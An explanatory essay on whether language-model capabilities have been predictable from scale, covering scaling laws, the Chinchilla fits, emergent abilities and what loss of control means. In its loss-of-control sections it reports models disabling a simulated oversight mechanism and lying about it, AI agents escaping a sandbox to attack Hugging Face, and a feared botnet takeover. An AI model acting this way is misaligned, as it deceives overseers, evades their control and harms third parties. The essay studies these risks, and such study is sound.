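# Whether AI capabilities have been predictable from scale, and what that implies for loss of control

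## What "predictable", "scale" and "loss of control" mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Over the past decade, developers improved AI mostly by training larger models on more text with more computing power. They can calculate some results of a larger training run before they pay for it, but other results have surprised them. People in the field disagree about whether this partial foresight gives anyone control over the technology. Even some who say that progress has gone as they expected say that control is at risk.

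Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the clearest case. Early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over the previous three years the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he would not have predicted the specific direction of code. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control over AI systems among the serious risks and called for slower improvement. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build better AI systems, which could carry progress beyond what people can understand and control. The second is that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had carried out an unauthorised attack on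 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

He had partly changed his mind, since he writes that the case for slowing down convinced him only "over the last few months". But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) had already called it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring, so he held the expectation and the worry at the same time. He also runs a company, and the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that readings of the September essay range from a marketing ploy ahead of a stock-market listing to a proposal that goes nowhere near far enough. Whatever his motives, the two statements may well be consistent, because "predictable" and "control" can each mean several different things.

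### How developers train and measure a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of parameters, which are numbers that determine its output for a given input. Before training, the parameters are random. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. Nobody enters facts or skills by hand. Programmers specify how the model learns and find out what it can do by testing it afterwards, according to an explainer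 from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Loss is the average error in this guessing. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Developers average this over text that the model did not see in training to get one number for the whole model. Better spelling, better recall of facts and better arithmetic all lower that number, so a drop in loss does not show which of them improved.

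Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Bengio and colleagues say the largest training runs probably use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They also report that compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to these measures of scale.

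Some people, including Amodei, also use "scale" more loosely, to include things that are not sizes. In the interview with Patel, he traced his expectations to a document he wrote around 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed some seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement as training grows, and two points about numerical stability. By his account, GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, generalised poorly because it learned from a narrow body of literary text, and GPT-2 did much better because it learned from text across the web. A formula that counts only tokens would not capture this difference in breadth.

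Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training makes it useful through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Post-training has become more important, which makes the older evidence about scale less applicable. Patel told Amodei that pre-training had public trends over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that scores rise log-linearly with training time, which means that each doubling of training adds roughly the same number of points. Other companies had published results of this kind for mathematics contests. For the wider variety of tasks, he relied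 on Anthropic's internal results.

More recently, the computing power spent while a model is in use has become another input. A reasoning system writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube" and made up reasons to fit. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Because longer reasoning often produces better answers, a model's capabilities no longer depend on training alone. They also depend on scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it memory, a web browser and other tools. Predicting how capable a model of a given size will be therefore requires specifying how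 long it may reason and with what tools.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctorate-level science questions. A score can be too high if the test questions were in the training data, since the model may have memorised the answers, and it will be too low if the model reasoned only briefly. A good score also doesn't fully predict how useful a model will be in practical work. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project.

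Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best systems of late 2025, the time horizon in software work was a little over two hours at a 50% success rate and about 25 minutes at 80%, so the choice of success rate alone changed the result about fivefold.

### Four questions inside "is it predictable?"

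Someone who calls AI predictable may mean its loss, a test score, a particular ability, a date or a behaviour, and the record differs for each. Loss falls smoothly as models grow. CSET contrasts this with scores on three-digit addition, which stayed poor up to a certain scale and then jumped. Researchers dispute whether such emergent abilities are real or come from the way they are scored. A particular ability may not depend on size alone, since models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. As for dates, Amodei forecast in 2025 that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months.

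Behaviour is another target of prediction. It concerns propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Its developers did not intend this, and they could not have predicted it from a curve of falling loss.

Predictions also differ in their inputs. A scaling law takes parameters, data and compute as inputs, but not time. A trend over time uses only dates. For example, the finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 relates task length to dates. It combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms, new training methods and larger budgets, and doesn't separate their contributions. To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster must also forecast how much compute developers will buy and when. CSET describes the scaling law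 as a question of science and the compute forecast as a question of economics.

The economic part can be the less certain one. Bengio and colleagues write that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits of energy, chips or data, and would grow about 3,000-fold if the recent trend continued. These figures differ by a factor of 24, or about two years of growth at fivefold a year. Even a perfect scaling law would not reduce this uncertainty, because it doesn't predict how much compute developers will use.

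"Predictable" can mean that a curve fits results researchers already have, or that someone could have forecast those results beforehand. For three-digit addition, researchers at Stanford later replaced the all-or-nothing score with one that gives credit for each correct digit. The jump became a smooth rise, from which they could derive the original scores. But CSET notes that the smoother measures came only after people had seen the jumps. Three-digit addition was therefore predictable from scale in the sense that a smooth curve fits the results, but this doesn't show that anyone could have forecast them.

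Amodei's statement that progress went about as he expected needs the same scrutiny, since he made it looking back. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* raises the possibility that he revised the story to suit the outcome, though its author does not think he did. Still, the evidence Amodei cites is fairly weak as a forecast. The 2017 document, as he describes it, lists ingredients and gives no timetable, and he told Patel that in 2019 he still gave the idea a chance of about 50%. That was a bolder bet than most people were making at the time, but it does not establish that he knew the pace to within a year or two.

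Whether a capability counts as predictable also depends on how large an error is acceptable. If task lengths double every seven months, a forecast that is off by one year gets the task length wrong by a factor of about 3.3, and one that is off by two years gets it wrong by a factor of nearly 11. Such errors may not matter to an investor, but they probably matter to a team that has to finish a safeguard before a dangerous ability arrives, because its lead time, the interval between a credible warning and the arrival, may be shorter than the error.

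Whether the forecast about code came true depends on how success is defined. Amodei told Patel that it came true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called lines of code a very weak criterion. Many people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, which he regards as a far stronger claim. Patel added that compilers, which translate code for machines, already write all the lines in one sense, so the share of lines is a poor measure of productivity. The forecast was right about lines of code at Anthropic, but it would have been wrong as a forecast about the work of software engineers in general, which Amodei says he never made.

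### What it would mean to lose control

Bengio and colleagues define control in their glossary as the ability to influence how a system behaves in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. They define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that insults its users does not meet this definition, because its developer can quickly withdraw it.

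They name three conditions for such a situation. The systems need sufficient capabilities, including the ability to hide their conduct from overseers, carry out long plans and evade attempts to shut them down. They need a propensity to use these capabilities against human intentions, either because someone directed them to or because training gave them goals nobody intended. And people have to deploy them where they can do harm, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to run code and move money. Scale bears most directly on capabilities and much less on propensity, and people decide how systems are deployed. This is one reason to be careful about inferring good control from good forecasts.

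Some laboratory findings concern the first two conditions together. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when asked, made false statements about having done so. Because the oversight was simulated and the instruction was extreme, the experiment shows that models can do this under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They relied on evidence published before December 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face happened after that.

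Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others find catastrophe implausible because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree because they have different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment, few of which can be tested decisively today.

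Loss of control can be a concern even if it is unlikely. Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. She argues that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover would be too much to accept for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner, in remarks quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. The European Commission has taken the possibility seriously enough to hire METR, the research group Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to support its regulators, and procurement records describe loss of control as something that "may result in large-scale safety or security threats".

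All of this concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people who would restrain them. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions because the AI does the job well or cheaply. They come to depend on it for important functions of society and can no longer easily take the decisions back, even though no system resists them.

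Two studies offer small signs of how that might begin. In a clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. These results suggest that a system can weaken human control without any goal of its own, in which case tests for deception or resistance to shutdown would not detect the problem. Both effects are far less serious than a society losing control of its institutions, and the doctors could presumably regain the skill with practice.

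The other distinction is between a local incident and a lasting loss of control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face's systems in a coordinated effort to complete their task. For a time, the people running the test clearly had no control over them. But the attack ended and nobody was hurt, so it doesn't meet the definition, which depends on whether people can regain control.

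TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports Amodei's worry, published in September 2026, that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of" seizing the whole internet through a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers under common command. Persistence matters because defenders who cannot clear the machines have not regained control. The window for this forecast closes in September 2027, but the forecast will be hard to score, since "could be capable of" might be true even if no such takeover happens.

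## How training loss follows scale

Training loss is probably the part of AI progress that developers forecast best, and the most popular formula for it has only five constants. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. The researchers then fitted this formula to the losses:

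L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers chose to match the measured losses as closely as possible. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. Some of it must come from language itself, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next, but the idea that E equals this inherent uncertainty is a conjecture. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. Both terms are power laws, which means that multiplying N or D by a given factor always cuts the corresponding term by the same percentage. With α = 0.34, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the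 model-size term by 54%.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its N<sup>α</sup> is about 4,870, so the model-size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Its D<sup>β</sup> is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of 1.94. The floor makes up 87% of that, and limited data adds about twice as much loss as limited model size. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 14%.

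Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. For Chinchilla, that is 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of √10, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86.

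So ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, or just under 4%, and a further tenfold increase by only about 0.05. These changes don't translate directly into test scores. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while average loss falls smoothly, scores on individual tasks may rise, level off or get worse.

### The corrected fit

The published constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 data points from a chart in the original paper. They read the position and colour of each dot in the image file, which gave them each loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers, models with very little training text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

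They found two faults in the original paper. It had rounded the constants too far. Writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens, because the exponent applies to such a large number. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best constants, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. A lead author at DeepMind confirmed this.

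| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term | 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> | 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> |
| Data term | 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup> | 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup> |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The two fits differ by only about 0.03 at Chinchilla's size, but the gap grows as models get larger. With the published constants, a developer could reach a loss of 1.75 using about 13,000 times Chinchilla's compute, whereas with the corrected constants no amount of compute would be enough, because 1.75 is more than two standard errors below the floor. Both formulas describe much the same training runs, and none of those runs came near the floor, so they provide little evidence about where it is.

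### Opposite advice on model size

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The two best-known studies of scaling gave conflicting advice on this.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reported experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a smooth power law with model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The paper concluded that the best way to use more training compute, C, was to increase the number of parameters as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the data as C<sup>0.27</sup>. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

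Developers trained very large models on relatively little text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). DeepMind's researchers acknowledged in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) that the company had also favored size with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

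Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Microsoft across a wide range of tasks. Its average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher's.

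With its published constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.98 for a model four times Chinchilla's size trained on a quarter of the data, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. Because loss falls so slowly with scale, closing that gap takes a lot of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching from the 2020 advice to the 2022 advice was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models on the scale of GPT-2, and four times for models on the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google.

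*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to three choices of method: whether to count embeddings as parameters, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to adjust the training settings to each model's size. Embeddings are the table of numbers that turns each token into an input for the network. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because this gave cleaner curves. In one of their small models, with two layers and about 390,000 counted parameters, the token embeddings would have added 6.4 million, or sixteen times as many. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, they would have added about 5%. Leaving out embeddings therefore reduces the counted size of the smallest models much more than that of the largest, which changes the slope of any line fitted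 through them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a different explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early training rather than finished runs. The explanations may well overlap, because a slow start affects short runs most.

The newer advice has held up better. Two of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best split agreed with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, but the third, the fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that this discrepancy came from the faulty fit, since their corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held under variations of the original method. It is less precise for training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, where Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens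 per parameter was consistent with the data.

The loss in the 2020 experiments fell smoothly, so the error would have been hard to see from the curve alone. A smooth curve is good evidence that the same training recipe will keep working at a larger scale, but it doesn't show that the recipe is the best available.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Most of the evidence so far consists of fits to finished training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts the company made before it knew the results. A run of GPT-4's size was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI needed to learn from small models whether the run would work.

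The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, a power law in compute plus a floor c, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began and used no partial results from it. The final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

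OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate on each problem in a group, rather than the ordinary score, which is the share of problems solved. This average changes noticeably when a model improves from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, while the ordinary score barely changes. But it can be calculated only if every small model solves every problem at least occasionally, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

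Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking given the odds when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger. GPT-4 did much better, although extrapolating from those models would have predicted a further decline. The GPT-4 Technical Report cites this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

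The loss forecast is strong evidence because it covered a factor of 10,000 in compute and came before the result. But OpenAI published the forecasts only together with the results and withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders have to take its account largely on trust. The success also owed a good deal to engineering, because OpenAI had trained the models in the same way on infrastructure built specifically to behave predictably across scales. A less careful developer might not have been able to repeat it.

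### How much small experiments can reveal

Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, studied what such care involves. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best results. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step.

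With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate one required 256. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

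This suggests that some reported failures of scaling laws were really failures of tuning, which is encouraging for prediction. But Lourie and colleagues also found that good tuning didn't make long extrapolations reliable. They estimated the same law several times from separate samples, each with 128 runs at four model sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data and then drifted apart, mainly because the estimates of the floor varied. The same problem affected a comparison of two network designs that differed in where they placed the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range. One design was better at every size they tested. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, the other design eventually overtook it if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

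Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity. They fitted the five-constant formula to four sets of real training results by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the results at least as well. When extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute required to reach a given loss. Some of the spread came from poor fitting, which a better algorithm they provide can remove. But on artificial data, even two curves whose fitting error was within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of about 75.

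The factor of 146 is compatible with OpenAI's forecast, which was accurate over a much longer range, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Starting from Chinchilla, the published constants imply that 14 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.08, and 146 times lowers it by about 0.13. A small error in the predicted loss of a planned run therefore corresponds to a very large error in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, a factor of 14 amounts to about 1.6 years and a factor of 146 to about three. Even with a very good loss forecast, it is harder to predict when a given loss will arrive than what loss a planned run will reach.

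### Reinforcement learning and reasoning time

All of this evidence comes from pre-training, but developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The formula for pre-training loss can't simply be applied to reinforcement learning, where progress is usually measured by the share of problems a model solves. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten.

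In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves relating performance to compute, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. Three constants set the ceiling, the steepness, and the amount of compute needed for half of the improvement. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They extrapolated from the early part of training to a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted its score on held-out problems. They also found that training methods differ in their ceilings, while many of the finer details mainly affect how quickly a model reaches its ceiling.

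Amodei's claim that reinforcement learning scores rise log-linearly may describe the same pattern. The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so measurements from that stretch would fit either description and would not show how close the ceiling is, which forecasters most need to know. The ceiling applies only to a particular model, training method and set of problems. A developer who starts from a better base model may reach a higher ceiling, and the old curve does not show how much higher.

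Reasoning time follows a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute the model used while answering. Repeated guessing illustrates why such gains must level off. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and an automatic check can recognise a correct answer. The model has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000, so further attempts add almost nothing. If the model could never solve the problem, no number of attempts would help. This is only a rough guide to real reasoning, because a model can also build on its earlier steps.

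Reinforcement learning therefore seems predictable in roughly the way pre-training is, at least for a fixed setup. But the record is much shorter, and a score on a chosen set of problems is a narrower measure than average loss over a large body of text.

### A fixed recipe without a date

The constants in a scaling law depend on the type of network, the mixture of training text and how developers choose the settings. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models cost less to run, so some developers train them on far more text than the rule recommends, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out.

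The law therefore doesn't predict progress that comes from improving the training recipe. The 2020 curves did not show that a different split between parameters and data would soon cut the compute needed by up to three-quarters. The surprise benefited developers, but anyone using the curves to judge how much time was left before a more capable model would have overestimated it, which is a dangerous mistake.

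The scaling law also cannot predict when a given loss will be reached without a separate forecast of how much compute developers will buy. Lowering Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.86 takes a tenfold increase in compute, which would take about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, or two and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

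## Whether abilities can be forecast before they appear

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show what a model will be able to do, because loss is an average over everything in the text. Companies that buy a model want to know whether it can do a particular kind of work, and safety teams whether it can do something dangerous. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether small models give any sign of what larger ones will be able to do.

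### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) framed the dispute by defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. As training compute increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of random guessing and then rise steeply.

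"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did not jump until 68 billion parameters and about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

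Scores that stay flat as models grow can also mislead people about what larger models could do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but used about eight times as much compute, and PaLM scored above chance.

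Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can change. For example, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues also recognized that the way tasks were scored could partly explain why abilities seemed to appear suddenly. On six of the emergent tasks, the probability that small models gave to the correct answer was already rising with scale while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this the scale at which the scores would jump.

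### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the apparent emergence of abilities mainly to how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

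| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 removes an average of one error per ten-token answer but barely changes the share of answers that are entirely correct. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 also removes one error, but increases that share by 24 percentage points. Counting wrong tokens would therefore show steady progress, while marking whole answers would show almost none and then a jump. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see, since a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 would score zero on a 100-question test more often than not.

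Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each whole answer as right or wrong, accuracy on longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

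Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence. Two all-or-nothing rules, one for exact wording and one for multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent. They also produced jumps in image models' scores, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models harshly.

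The paper acknowledges that its independence assumption is false, since one mistake in a sum often causes another. The formula still reproduces the general shape of the published jumps, and the explanation is convincing for exact-match tasks.

Schaeffer drew a much larger conclusion in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He said of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not establish this, because others had already seen the jumps by the time the researchers chose scoring methods that showed smoother improvement.

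Even with the right measure, a small error in forecasting per-token accuracy can lead to a large error in forecasting how many answers will be entirely right. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 98% makes about 13% of answers entirely right, while 99% makes about 37% entirely right.

Users also often need the whole answer to be correct. A computer program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. If only complete answers are useful, the jump in usefulness is real, even though the underlying skill grew steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the score's mathematical form.

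The smoother score still gives some warning. Someone who sees per-token accuracy rise from 0.50 to 0.60 knows the model is improving long before it becomes useful. OpenAI used a similar idea for its GPT-4 coding forecasts.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Partial credit can't explain all the jumps Wei and colleagues reported, because some were on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, studied such tests in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks.

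They plotted scores against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes then fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss. On eight sets of tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and mathematics word problems in each language. (The figure of 2.2 is not comparable with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because the text and tokens were different.)

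For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Its curve also bent at the threshold, but the score had already been improving before that point.

They argue that this earlier improvement need not reflect knowledge. For example, a model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model knows no more answers than the first, and its score is better only because it isn't overconfident. A smooth score can therefore improve when the ability in question hasn't, which makes it less reliable as an early warning.

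A known threshold would be useful for forecasting because a developer could use a scaling law to estimate how much compute would bring loss down to 2.2. But the researchers found the threshold by training models that crossed it, and they have no method for finding the threshold of an ability that no model has yet. Even a known loss threshold doesn't give a precise compute threshold, because scaling-law estimates of the compute needed to reach a particular loss are uncertain.

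Some newer evidence also points to real jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. All-or-nothing scoring could not have produced these changes. However, the models were small, and a sudden change in vocabulary is quite different from a new ability to write software.

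### How luck in training can produce a jump

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a graph of scores against size cannot show how much of a rise is due to luck. Training begins from random parameters and presents the text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of different seeds to see how much the seed affects scores.

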